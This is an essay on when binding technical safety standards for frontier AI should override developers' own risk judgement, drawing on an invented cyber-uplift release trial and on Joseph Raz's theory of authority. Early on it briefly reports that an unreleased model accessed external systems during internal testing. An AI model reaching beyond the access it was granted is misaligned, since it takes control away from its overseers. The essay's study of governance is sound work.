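# When binding technical safety standards should replace AI developers' own judgement about risk

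## What a safety standard is, and what it means for one to replace judgement

A technical safety standard is a written specification of tests, limits or safeguards against which an inspector can check a product or the company that makes it. Governments enforce such standards for cars, pipelines, diagnostic tests and much else. The companies that train frontier AI models ("developers"), meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable that exist, still mostly judge for themselves how dangerous a model is and which safeguards are enough. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and asked the US Congress for mandatory requirements. Binding standards differ a great deal in how much of the developer's judgement they would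 replace.

### One release decision under four regimes

In an invented case, a developer wants to know whether its finished model would help someone break into a company's network. It recruits 200 people of similar skill and gives half of them the model. Twenty of the 100 people without the model get into a simulated network, compared with 26 of the 100 with it. The six extra break-ins could easily be luck, since the 95% confidence interval on the difference runs from about -6 to 18 percentage points. The model might not help at all, or it might nearly double the success rate. The developer can release the model, hold it back, or add safeguards and test again.

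With no rule in place, the developer's executives decide, on whatever grounds they like, and nobody outside need ever learn of the trial.

Now suppose the law obliges the developer to follow its own published policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve such policies and describes them as protocols for keeping risk at an acceptable level. A developer that had promised to withhold any model with a gain above 5 points would have to withhold this one. But the developer set that threshold and can change it. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was tightening its controls, but a developer with the same power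 could loosen them.

A binding floor, by contrast, leaves the developer to judge any model that passes. Say the law forbids release when a trial of this size shows a gain of more than 10 points. A model that shows a gain of 6 points passes, but the developer must still decide whether to release it. It may hold the model back because the upper end of the interval is 18 points. OpenAI (2026) claims to treat the law this way, describing some of its internal practices as going beyond current legal requirements.

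In the final case, the trial and the 10-point limit are the same, but the result now decides whether the model is released. The standard has replaced the developer's judgement, because the developer releases the model because it passed and no longer acts on its own view of the remaining risk.

If the model had scored 12 points, neither the floor nor the replacement would have allowed its release, however sure the developer was that it was harmless. So even a floor overrides the developer's judgement when the developer is less cautious than the standard. The floor and the replacement differ only in what a passing score means.

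The wording of the standard may not reveal which of the two it is. Few legislators would want to forbid a developer from being more careful than the law requires, so a standard is more likely to replace judgement indirectly. Regulators and courts accept a pass as enough proof, competitors are releasing their own models, and the developer stops looking for further risks. A broader duty that still applies after a pass makes this less likely. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a US study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, gives the example of American employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. A developer under a duty like that could not rely on its 6 points if its own staff had found an attack that the trial missed.

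*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafting committees from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, describes who performs the risk assessment as the "critical issue". The committee can assess hazards that are specific and already known, or it can leave manufacturers to assess the hazards they identify themselves. Only a committee that has done the assessment itself can write a standard that replaces the manufacturer's judgement.

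### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based standards

The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Under this definition, a standard need not be law or compulsory. It becomes binding when the law requires a developer to meet it and penalizes failure.

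Prescriptive standards specify the measures a developer must take. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) suggests, as an AI example, a rule that a chatbot must respond with details of a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. An inspector can check compliance in minutes. The drawback, according to the National Academies, is that such rules address the harm that prompted them only indirectly and leave little room to switch when someone finds a better method. For example, Coglianese and Crum point out that a ban on using race as a variable will not stop a model from discriminating if it learns to do so from postcodes.

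Performance-based standards, such as the 10-point limit, set the measured result and leave the method open. The limit applies to something closer to the harm, and the developer may meet it by retraining the model, filtering its output or vetting its users. But such a standard is only as reliable as the measurement. With 100 people in each group, a model whose true effect was 14 points would pass more than one time in four. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can write good performance tests for general-purpose models, because the harmful outputs are too many and too hard to define. They make an exception for narrow functions, such as AI-assisted braking, where the system can take the same test as any other brake.

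Management-based standards specify the process a developer must follow to manage risk. Coglianese and Lazer named this type in *Management-Based Regulation*, drawing on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Applied to AI, such a standard might require the developer to list the ways its model could do harm, pay people to attack it ("red-teaming"), write down how it will respond to the findings, and repeat the exercise as the model changes. Coglianese and Crum prefer this type for AI because, they argue, regulators know less than developers and the technology changes too fast for fixed limits. The National Academies caution that an agency may lack the expertise to review each firm's plan or to check whether the firm carries it out.

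In the release case, a management-based standard would require the developer to run a trial and document its reasoning, but would probably leave the developer to judge the 6 points. A fully binding standard can therefore replace very little of the developer's judgement.

In practice, these categories overlap. The Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, quotes a US court that in 1988 found little practical difference between a performance standard requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark and a design standard requiring cars to have lights. A review on the UK government's website found that regulators rarely use pure goals or pure rules. They tend to supplement goals with guidelines and "safe harbours" (ways of complying that the regulator accepts in advance), and to add exceptions to rules.

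### How outsiders check

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation adopted it formally in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In the version for AI that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose, the developer writes the case and an evaluator, perhaps a regulator, judges it. To argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, the developer would:

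- have a red team work out how an attacker might use the model;
- design test tasks that any such attacker would need the model to manage;
- show that the model fails those tasks even after extra training on them.

The 26 successes in the invented trial would be awkward for that argument, though not fatal.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend turning safety cases into hard standards "where appropriate". Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is supposed to be flexible and particular to its context, and that turning it into a rule defeats its purpose. Their objection is persuasive for whole safety cases but weaker for parts that recur from model to model, such as the minimum size of a trial. Fixing a rule for those parts has little downside and stops a developer from choosing a test too small to find anything. Safety cases can also fail by becoming what Feakins and colleagues call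 "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision already taken.

In a third-party audit, someone outside the company examines its tests, records or procedures. Coglianese and Crum speculate that an outside reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep monitoring after release and withdraw certification if new evidence undermines the safety case. An audit's value depends on what the auditor checks against, because confirming that a developer followed its own policy does not establish whether the policy was strict enough.

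Conformity assessment means checking a product or process against the stated requirements of a standard. It needs requirements that two inspectors would interpret the same way. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a European specification for diagnostic tests for diseases such as HIV, which sets the number of experiments, who administers the test, what they must record and which scores are acceptable. Under EU product law, a manufacturer that meets a recognised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it has also met the broader legal requirement behind the standard. The standard remains formally voluntary, but in practice the presumption is one of the likelier ways for a standard to replace judgement, because it gives the manufacturer a legal reason to do no more once it has passed.

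### Obeying, learning from, deferring to and fearing a standard

Suppose the trial result is 12 points, which is over the limit, and the developer's engineers have decent reasons to think the result overstates the danger. The developer holds the model back anyway. An inspector who sees only this conduct can tell that the developer obeyed the standard, but not which of three possible motives it had.

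A developer may have withheld a model only because it feared the fine for violating a safety standard. In that case, its view of the risk never changed, and it would release the model as soon as the expected profit exceeded the expected penalty.

The developer may have treated the limit as evidence about the danger. It might have reasoned that the committee that chose 10 points knew of attacks its own engineers had never seen, raised its estimate of the danger, and then decided for itself. In that case, better evidence from the engineers would change its mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a somewhat similar approach, saying that the company's approach is "informed by" risk management standards such as ISO 42001.

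Or it may have deferred, acting on the standard because it is the standard and setting its own weighing of the risk aside. Neither a smaller fine nor a cleverer argument from the engineers would have moved it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that this can be the rational thing to do, even for someone with views of their own. (Clymer and colleagues use "deference" for something else, namely trusting the advice of AI systems about whether other AI systems are safe.)

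A standard fully replaces a developer's judgement only if the developer defers to it. Fear of a fine can produce the same conduct for a while, but the developer will keep looking for a way around the standard. According to the National Academies, firms discount even large liabilities for accidents because they believe no accident will happen, they expect bankruptcy or insurance to limit what they pay, or misconduct earns them more than it costs. A fine for skipping a required test avoids some of these problems because a regulator can impose it before anyone is harmed, but the developer can still weigh the fine against the profit from skipping the test.

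### How likely is harm, and how much is acceptable?

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release means asking how large the risk is and whether that risk is acceptable, and a standard may replace the developer's judgement on either question. The first edition of ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) calls evaluating risk, by estimating the probability and size of a harm, "an empirical scientific activity". Judging safety means deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on the society concerned. The 2014 edition keeps this division in its definitions, where safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the risk people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

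In the release case, the factual part covers how much the model helps attackers, how many of them would use it and what damage they would do. The value part is whether the model's benefits make that damage worth accepting, and on whose behalf. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about release, particularly if one sells the model and the other runs a hospital network.

A law could prescribe a trial with 1,000 people in each group, which would cut the uncertainty to about 4 points either way, and let the developer decide what gain is tolerable. This would replace some of the developer's factual judgement but none of its value judgement. Or the law could set the tolerable risk and let the developer estimate the actual risk. Clymer and colleagues describe such a threshold, using a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example. But a developer that dislikes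 the threshold can understate the risk. The 10-point limit with its prescribed trial replaces both the factual and the value judgement, at least for the one danger the trial measures.

The division is less clean than the 1990 guide implies. Someone has to decide what to do with an interval that runs from minus 6 to plus 18. One analyst writes "no significant effect" and the model is released, while another writes "could nearly double the success rate" and it is held back. They have the same data but differ over which mistake they would rather make. OpenAI faced such a choice in December 2025 and took the cautious option, planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's Bloomberg Government brief *OpenAI* (2025). That classification includes a decision about who should carry the burden of doubt as well as a judgement of fact.

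Pouget and Zuhdi found that committee members at the European standards bodies were also reluctant to make the value judgement of how much risk to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, is acceptable, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed, and wanted such decisions to stay within the democratic process.

The case for leaving the decision with developers rests mostly on the factual part of the judgement. The developer ran the trial, so it knows how hard the red team tried and which results were left out of the final report. Coglianese and Crum are surely right that a regulator usually starts out knowing less. But the developer also earns money when it releases the model, while much of the harm from a break-in falls on strangers, so it has a motive to read an ambiguous result generously. Knowing a lot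 about a model also doesn't give anyone a special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. People who agree on all of this still disagree about binding standards, because they differ over how much the motive biases the developer's use of what it knows, and over whether a committee with less information would do better.

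## Raz's argument that following a directive can beat deciding for oneself

On Joseph Raz's account of authority, whether a developer should defer to a standards committee depends mainly on whether the committee would do better than the developer, despite knowing less. Raz held that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. He called this the service conception and set it out in the article *Authority and Justification* (1985) and the book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He restated it and replied to some of his critics in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

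Raz wanted to explain how an adult who can weigh reasons could have a duty to submit to someone else's judgement. He answered that people value judging for themselves mainly because it helps them act on the right reasons, and that other methods sometimes do this better. People set alarm clocks and fit speed limiters, for example. Obeying an authority can be another such method, and a person who chooses it for good reasons is still using their own judgement.

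A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a police officer's order is a reason to do something. Craig (2009), in *Raz and His Critics*, borrows R. B. Friedman's labels for this difference, under which the doctor is "an authority" and the officer is "in authority". A standards committee could be either. A developer that takes the 10-point limit as evidence treats the committee as an authority on break-ins. Raz's argument is about a developer that defers to the committee and so treats it as in authority.

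### What the arbitrator's decision replaces

Raz's main example is of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, having agreed to abide by the decision. Suppose a builder claims £10,000 from a client, who offers £4,000 because the roof leaks. The arbitrator examines the contract and the roof and awards £7,000. The client now has a new reason to pay £7,000, but she can't just add it to her old reasons. The arbitrator has already allowed for the leak, so if the client deducts another £1,000 for it, she counts it twice. If both parties go back to acting on their own reading of the contract, they have wasted the arbitrator's fee.

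The *dependence thesis* generalises the arbitrator's approach, holding that authorities should base their directives on reasons that "already independently apply" to the people they direct. In the release case, those would include the developer's reasons not to help people break into others' networks and its reasons to offer a useful product. Placani (2021) writes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz allowed some indirect considerations, such as the needs of a bureaucracy. A regulator could therefore choose one trial design over another partly because its inspectors can check it, but it could not choose a limit to protect an established company from competition.

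Raz's *normal justification thesis* is the usual test of whether an authority is legitimate. It holds that the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

Because the thesis compares two ways of deciding, a standard can satisfy it while being wrong fairly often, provided the developer alone would do worse. The comparison covers what the developer does as well as what it knows. A developer with the best estimate of its model's abilities still does badly if it releases models it has good reason to withhold. Raz treated reasons as facts that hold whatever a person believes, as Kirby points out, so the reasons that count may not be the ones the developer cares about. If a developer has a reason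 not to expose hospitals to break-ins, a standard that protects hospitals serves the developer in Raz's sense, even if its executives see only lost revenue.

Using drug law as an example, Raz argued that he could better avoid endangering himself and others by obeying the law than by relying on his own judgement, because experts knew more about the dangers and because other people's compliance let him act with more confidence. He added that these benefits are not guaranteed, and that a law that reflected the interests of drug companies rather than consumers might have no authority over him. The same goes for an AI standard written by a committee dominated by developers' employees. It might be fully enforceable, but it would not give a developer better guidance than its own judgement.

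According to the *pre-emption thesis*, a legitimate directive is a reason to act that should "exclude and take the place of some of" the subject's other reasons, rather than be weighed alongside all of them. Raz analysed this as an ordinary reason to do as directed combined with an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. An exclusionary reason wins "not by weight but by kind", as Raz puts it in a phrase quoted by Placani. A large enough profit can outweigh a strong reason, but if profit is among the excluded reasons, its size makes no difference.

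A directive excludes only some reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager whose instruction might pre-empt an employee's belief that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. If a model scored 12 points, the 10-point limit would exclude the developer's reasons for releasing it: the revenue, a rival's launch, and the engineers' belief that the trial overstated the danger. It would not exclude reasons for caution, because Raz lets people act on reasons that favour what the directive requires. If the model scored 6, a rule that only forbids release above 10 would require nothing of the developer and so exclude none of its reasons.

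Raz's argument therefore supports a binding minimum standard more easily than one that replaces the developer's judgement. For a pass to decide whether a model is released, the standard would have to pre-empt the developer's reasons for holding the model back, and the developer would have to do better by ignoring those reasons. That might be true where extra caution is harmful, for example if the model is the best available tool for finding security holes and defenders are waiting for it, but in most cases it would be hard to show.

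Governments tend to claim more authority than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thought states claim that their laws pre-empt all of a citizen's reasons unless the law provides otherwise, for example by requiring reasonable care. A general duty to deal with recognised hazards would be another such exception.

### Why not just give the standard a lot of weight?

A developer might agree that the committee often knows better and still prefer to treat the standard as one important consideration among others. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz replies with an argument about error rates, which is easier to follow with invented numbers.

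Suppose a developer makes 100 decisions about whether to release a model. Using its own judgement, it gets 20 wrong. The standard gives the wrong answer in 10, and the two sets of mistakes are independent. The developer and the standard would disagree in 26 cases. The standard would be right in 18 of them and the developer in 8.

| How the developer decides | Wrong decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
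| On its own judgement | 20 |
| By giving the standard extra weight, which changes its mind in half of the disagreements | 15 |
| By following the standard every time | 10 |
| By overriding the standard in 8 cases, and being right in 6 of them | 6 |

Giving the standard extra weight is better than ignoring it, but worse than obeying it. Whenever the developer overrules the standard, it relies on its own judgement, which has a poorer record. To get the full benefit of the standard, the developer has to stop re-weighing each case.

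This holds only if the developer can't tell which disagreements it is right about. In the last row it can, so disobeying selectively works better than always obeying. Raz argued that someone with extra information about where an authority is weak may have found an area where it has no authority over them. That seems right, but the developer would still have to identify those areas reliably. A developer that feels surest about the models it most wants to sell could easily do worse than 15.

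The table also counts every mistake equally, but under the normal justification thesis some mistakes matter more than others. Wrongly releasing a model that opens hospital networks to attackers is a much worse failure to act on one's reasons than delaying a harmless model by a month. A standard that led to more mistakes than the developer's own judgement could still have authority if those mistakes were mostly delays.

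### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

The arbitrator's award binds the client even if the arbitrator got the sum wrong. If only correct awards were binding, the client would have to work out the right sum herself before she knew whether to pay. Raz accepted that the parties could be entitled to ignore an award in some cases, for example if the arbitrator was bribed or drunk, or if important new evidence emerged.

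He also distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of adding about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though it may be out by less than one. Another total might be out by thousands and look right until somebody redoes the addition. People can spot a clear mistake without repeating the authority's work, so they could disregard clearly mistaken directives and still get most of the benefit of having an authority. Raz declined to say whether authority has this limit, but he denied that great mistakes generally cancel authority, because finding them takes the reasoning that the authority was there to replace.

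Engineers might think the standard gives the wrong result for the model that scored 12 points. In one version of this case, the committee has enlarged each group in the trial from 100 people to 120 but forgotten to update its formula, which still divides by 100. The 12 extra break-ins therefore count as 12 points, when the true figure is 10, which is within the limit. Anyone who reads the standard can see the error, and correcting it does not damage the committee's authority.

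In another version, the engineers argue that the simulated network is far easier to enter than a real one, so that 12 points in the trial corresponds to only 2 in the real world. They may be right, in which case the committee's mistake is a great one. But to show this, they would have to redo the committee's comparison of simulated and real networks, using their own assumptions, with a launch date approaching. On Raz's view, the developer should withhold the model. The engineers can still think the committee wrong, publish their argument and ask for an amendment, because pre-emption restricts only what people act on.

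The distinction between clear mistakes and other mistakes is harder to apply to AI than to arithmetic. An engineer may immediately see a flaw that takes an inspector weeks to confirm, and a developer with a model to sell has a motive to call every flaw clear. Someone other than the developer would need to rule quickly on whether a mistake is clear.

The exception for new evidence is a bigger problem. An arbitrator decides one dispute, whereas a test limit applies to models that nobody on the committee had seen when they wrote it, so important new evidence will keep turning up. If every such discovery released developers from the standard, it would soon bind no one, but if none did, developers would be deferring to a committee whose knowledge was out of date. The normal justification thesis suggests that an ageing standard keeps its authority for as long as developers do better by following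 it, outdated parts included, than by deciding for themselves. Under rapid change that may not be long, so the case for deferring depends partly on revising the standard often.

### Matters better decided for oneself

Raz did not think obedience was always justified, even where it would produce better decisions. His *independence condition* requires that, on the matter in question, it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help. Raz gave the example of parents who let their children make choices that the parents would make better, because that is how children learn to rely on themselves. In cultures where people choose their own spouses, a person who left the choice to somebody else would miss part of what marriage is in that culture. He thought drug safety was different because a law about which drugs are safe doesn't force anyone to take them.

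A release decision is much more like drug safety than marriage. Most of the people who would suffer from a break-in had no say in the decision, and a company has little basis for claiming that its character depends on setting its own limit on how much its product may help burglars.

Raz's argument about children also applies to developers. He argued that people need practice in judging because they will often have nobody else to rely on. Developers have to rely on their own judgement whenever a model does something that no standard covers. If they stop looking for dangers once a model has passed, they will be worse at finding them when they next need to. This is a reason for standards to leave some judgements to developers, though it hardly applies to routine matters such as the minimum size of a trial.

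Raz conceded that the value of deciding for oneself and the value of deciding well may sometimes be impossible to weigh against each other, and that there is then no answer to whether the authority is legitimate. Placani raises this as an objection to the whole theory. This problem is more serious for a patient choosing a treatment than for a company releasing a product.

### How would the developer know?

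Raz added in 2006 that an authority must be *knowable*, meaning that people can form reliable beliefs about whether it meets the conditions for legitimacy. If they can't, they would be obeying it haphazardly. They need not have investigated, but an inquiry as thorough as the matter's importance warrants would have to give them the answer.

That requirement is hard to meet for AI, because no developer has made 100 release decisions of this sort and then learned which were wrong. A developer that withholds a model never learns whether it would have done harm, and the worst harms are too rare to produce a track record. A developer could instead look for indirect evidence. It could check whether the committee published its reasoning and whether the members had money at stake, or deliberately train a dangerous model and see whether the prescribed trial detects the danger. These checks would provide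 some evidence of the standard's reliability, but much less evidence of whether the standard is more reliable than the developer's own judgement.

Kirby argues that Raz never settled whether the subjects of an authority must believe that it is legitimate. In the 2006 article it seems they must, since Raz claimed that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgement to decide whom to obey. Elsewhere, Raz held that a government can have authority over people who sincerely reject it, and even that Nazis and religious extremists are part of the reason for having one. Kirby thinks Raz must either require belief, which leaves a government with no authority over those who still disagree after honest inquiry, or give up the claim that everyone under an authority still relies on their own judgement.

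A possible reply for Raz was that people of normal capacities can "in principle" see that a sound justification is sound. Kirby responds by supposing that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was right about politics, and that his opponent John Rawls studied the question thoroughly and could not agree. Saying that Rawls could have agreed in principle then means only that he could have agreed if he were someone else, which is equally true of Kirby's dog.

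It seems better to drop the belief requirement for binding AI standards. Otherwise a developer could escape a standard's authority by being confident enough, and overconfident developers most need the standard. Dropping the requirement also sacrifices less than in Kirby's cases, because a company's reliance on its own judgement matters less than a citizen's. But it makes it more important that courts, legislators and outside experts can check whether developers should defer to the standard.

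Placani raises a different objection. A developer that has shown it would do better by treating the committee's directives as binding has a reason to act as if the committee were legitimate, but that is not the same as a reason to believe that it is. A supporter of Raz could reply that legitimacy normally consists in meeting his conditions, so believing that the committee is legitimate adds little to believing that it meets them. Placani notes, however, that Raz didn't think the conditions were always sufficient, so this reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The difference hardly matters for a release decision, because a developer that merely acts as if the limit were legitimate still withholds the 12-point model.

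Placani's objection from vagueness is more serious. Sometimes people can't settle whether following an authority helps them conform better to reason. Even if everyone agreed that a standard would prevent forty break-ins a year and delay useful security tools by six months, they might still be unable to say whether developers who followed it were conforming better to their reasons, and more data would not help.

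### Is the frontier developer an expert pharmacologist?

The normal justification thesis compares a particular authority with a particular person on one kind of question, so Raz concluded that authority is piecemeal. A government may have authority over one person but not another, or over the same person on only some matters. In *The Morality of Freedom* he suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, and that someone who has lived beside a river all their life may not be subject to it on the river's navigation. Raz accepted that on his theory governments probably have less authority than they claim.

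The pharmacologist would be exempt from the moral duty to defer, but not necessarily from enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a state's power to impose duties from its justification for making and enforcing rules, which it may have even if nobody has a duty to obey. So an inspector could be right to fine the pharmacologist. The pharmacologist might also have other moral reasons to comply, since Raz allowed that such reasons can exist even when the authorities are not legitimate.

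A frontier developer is arguably in the pharmacologist's position, because it usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. If a regulator could improve the developer's decisions only by knowing more, following its standard would often make them worse.

But Raz's pharmacologist has no commercial interest in the drug. A closer comparison to an AI developer is a pharmacologist whose employer has spent a billion dollars on a new drug and has just heard that a rival will launch next month. Even this comparison is too favourable to the developer, because a company is not a single expert. The engineers who know how hard the red team tried may not be the executives who decide on release, and the executives know only what is reported to them.

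Greater wisdom is only one of Raz's grounds for accepting an authority. Another is that the authority may have a steadier will, less open to bias and temptation. This ground applies to experts too, perhaps more strongly, because they can think of more ways to explain away a bad result. A committee that sets a 10-point limit before anyone has run the trial can't adjust it to suit a model that scores 12, whereas a developer could adjust a limit in its own policy.

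Regulators have biases too. An official may fear blame for an accident far more than blame for a delay, or may hope for a job in the industry. The result of Raz's test depends on whether these pressures distort the committee's decisions less than commercial pressure distorts the developer's, which is an empirical question that can't be settled by the philosophical argument.

Raz also thought an authority could achieve things its subjects have reason to achieve but can't achieve alone. Suppose five developers would each prefer to test for three more months if the others did the same, but each expects to lose customers by waiting alone. Even with perfect information about their models, all five could release them too early. A rule binding all five would give them the delay they each have reason to want. Raz compared such cases to the scene of an accident, where rescuers need someone in charge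 in order to save lives.

The need for coordination is probably the strongest ground for binding expert developers. It is a reason to have some common limit, but does little to settle whether that limit should be 10 points or 8. The argument also depends on competitors following the rule. If a sixth developer in another country ignores it and takes the customers, the other five may have lost sales without making anyone safer.

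The last relevant ground is that deciding for oneself takes time and money and causes anxiety. This ground is weak for frontier developers, which can afford a large trial and make decisions important enough to justify one. It is much stronger for a hospital that buys the model. The hospital can't rerun the trial, so it may do best to follow a standard on which models are fit to use.

None of these grounds determines how much risk strangers should bear. Under Raz's test, whoever comes closer to the right answer would make that decision. But Stephen Darwall, Kenneth Himma and democratic theorists question whether deciding better is enough to give anyone the right to command.

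Any exemption the developer has is therefore partial. When a model scores 12 points, the developer is likely to know best how to bring the score down. But it has a much weaker claim to set the limit, choose the size of the trial it must pass, or decide alone whether everyone should wait.

The law would also struggle to exempt particular companies for their expertise. Every developer will think that, like the pharmacologist, it knows enough to be exempt, and a regulator that could tell which were right would already have much of the expertise it supposedly lacks. It would be easier to exempt certain questions, so that every developer must meet the same limit but can choose how.

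## Objections to Raz, and democratic and other grounds for authority

Suppose a testing firm has assessed more AI models than anyone else, and more accurately. A developer that always followed the firm's instructions would release fewer dangerous models than if it decided for itself, so the firm seems to have authority over the developer on Raz's test. Yet if the developer ignored an instruction to withhold a model, the firm would have no right to demand an explanation, let alone impose a fine. Several of Raz's critics conclude that he confused having authority with giving good advice.

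### Does the better judge have a right to command?

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall makes this objection with the example of a financial expert. He supposes that he would act better on his reasons to save for retirement if he did whatever the expert directed. That would meet Raz's normal justification thesis. But if he bought a different fund, he would at worst be foolish. He wouldn't have wronged the expert or have to answer to her. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that genuine authority entails accountability, and that meeting Raz's thesis doesn't establish it.

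Raz replied in 2010 that the expert has no authority, but that she doesn't satisfy his thesis either. McBride (2011) reconstructs the reply in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Before the expert speaks, only she knows which fund is best. Once she names it and Darwall believes her because she is an expert, he knows too, so he gains nothing by treating her words as an order. On this view, expertise confers authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination or a need to draw a precise line where the reasons leave a vague one.

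Coyne (2021), in *Liberal Theories of Political Authority*, finds this reply unconvincing. In a similar case he discusses, an expert cook tells a friend to slice a fish lengthwise. The cook's reason is a fact about fish, such as that the bones break if you cut across, but the friend's only reason is that the cook told her to, so she is still putting his directive in place of her own judgement. Coyne also discusses an argument against Raz's reply from the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz. Once the law tells people to drive on the left, they know which side to use as well as the legislature does, so if shared knowledge ends the expert's authority, it should end the legislature's too.

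Raz can partly answer Hershovitz, because the fund was already the best one before the expert named it, whereas the left became the safe side only because the law chose it. But a driver who can see everyone else on the left doesn't need an order to join them, so even here the authority may add little once most drivers follow the rule.

If Raz is right, a standards committee's knowledge of break-ins gives a developer reason to believe what the committee says, but no duty to obey it. Any duty to obey would come from the committee's choice of a limit. The evidence might show that harm rises steadily as a model's gain goes from 5 points to 15, with no natural cutoff. Somebody has to choose a limit, such as 10, and the choice does little good unless every developer keeps to it.

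In Darwall's other example, a man who lacks the willpower to get up in the morning hires someone to order him out of bed. He would be foolish to dwell on how warm the bed is, but whether he stays there is still up to him. Raz insisted that the man has a real reason to stop relying on his own assessment, because doing so will get him up. Coyne thinks Raz is right about the reason but Darwall is right about authority, because ignoring the order would only be irrational. Similarly, if a developer hires an auditor to stop it from rushing a launch, overruling the auditor may be very unwise, but that doesn't give the auditor a right to command the developer.

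Himma (2007) raises a different objection in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*. If his doctor tells him to eat more vegetables, he can benefit from her knowledge by giving her opinion great weight, without giving up the freedom to act on his own view. He has good reason to keep that freedom, since nobody cares more about his interests than he does. Himma makes an exception where the doctor knows so much more than the patient that second-guessing her is likely to end badly. He is tempted to think this is common, but leaves it as an empirical question.

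One answer is Raz's argument that obeying a better judge leads to fewer errors than merely giving its view extra weight. Himma's example also applies poorly to AI. A patient has every motive to get the decision about their own health right, but a developer deciding whether to expose hospitals to break-ins is mostly deciding about other people's interests, which some people care about more than the developer does.

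### Weight, exclusion or habit

Other critics accept that directives can bind people but deny that directives work by excluding reasons. Himma (2024) reports in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that Stephen Perry and Emran Mian regard Raz's exclusionary reasons as ordinary reasons that outweigh the opposing ones. On their view, the 10-point limit is a strong reason to withhold the model, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

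Himma argues that people never need exclusionary reasons to make decisions. One of Raz's examples is Ann, who is offered a complicated investment that expires at midnight. She is too tired and upset to trust her own judgement, so she turns it down without deciding whether it is a good investment. Raz took her to be acting on an exclusionary reason, which here is a reason not to act on the investment's merits. Himma replies that it is just as coherent to describe her as weighing ordinary reasons. For instance, her tiredness makes an expensive mistake more likely, which counts against accepting.

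Ann rejects the offer on either view, but the disagreement matters more when the person weighing the reasons is biased. Gur (2018) argues in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons* that people misjudge the balance of reasons in predictable ways. They overrate their own abilities, favour conclusions that suit them, give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and care too little about the future. Law can counteract these biases, but if a person simply weighs the law along with all the other reasons, the biases still determine the result.

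All four biases could affect a release decision. Engineers may overrate their red team, and executives may treat a gain of 6 points as no gain. A company that has released five models without trouble may find it hard to imagine trouble with the sixth. It may also give more weight to the revenue it expects next month than to break-ins that may not begin until next year.

Giving a standard extra weight may not be enough to correct a developer's bias. Suppose releasing a model would bring £8 million of benefits and £12 million of expected damage, so the developer ought to withhold it. Because it wants the revenue, the developer estimates the damage at only £6 million. It adds £1 million out of respect for the standard, gets £7 million, and releases the model. Adding £3 million would have prevented the release, but not if the benefits had been £10 million. The weight needed depends on the size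 of the bias and of the benefits, and the developer chooses the weight. An exclusionary reason doesn't have this problem, provided the developer actually leaves the excluded reasons out.

Gur's argument is about biases that cause people to make mistakes when they are trying to judge well. An executive who knows that releasing a model will cause £12 million in damage and releases it anyway isn't making that sort of mistake. A better method of deliberating won't change the executive's mind, though penalties may.

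Gur doesn't accept exclusion either. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, he thinks people can recognise a gravely immoral application of a law only by considering the whole balance of reasons. He proposes that a reasonably just legal system gives people reason to adopt a disposition to comply, which they can override. A developer could build such a disposition into its routines, for example by budgeting on the assumption that models above the limit won't launch and by giving someone outside the sales department the power to block a release. It would then withhold a 12-point model without much debate, but might still override that disposition if an attack on hospitals were under way and only that model could find the weakness.

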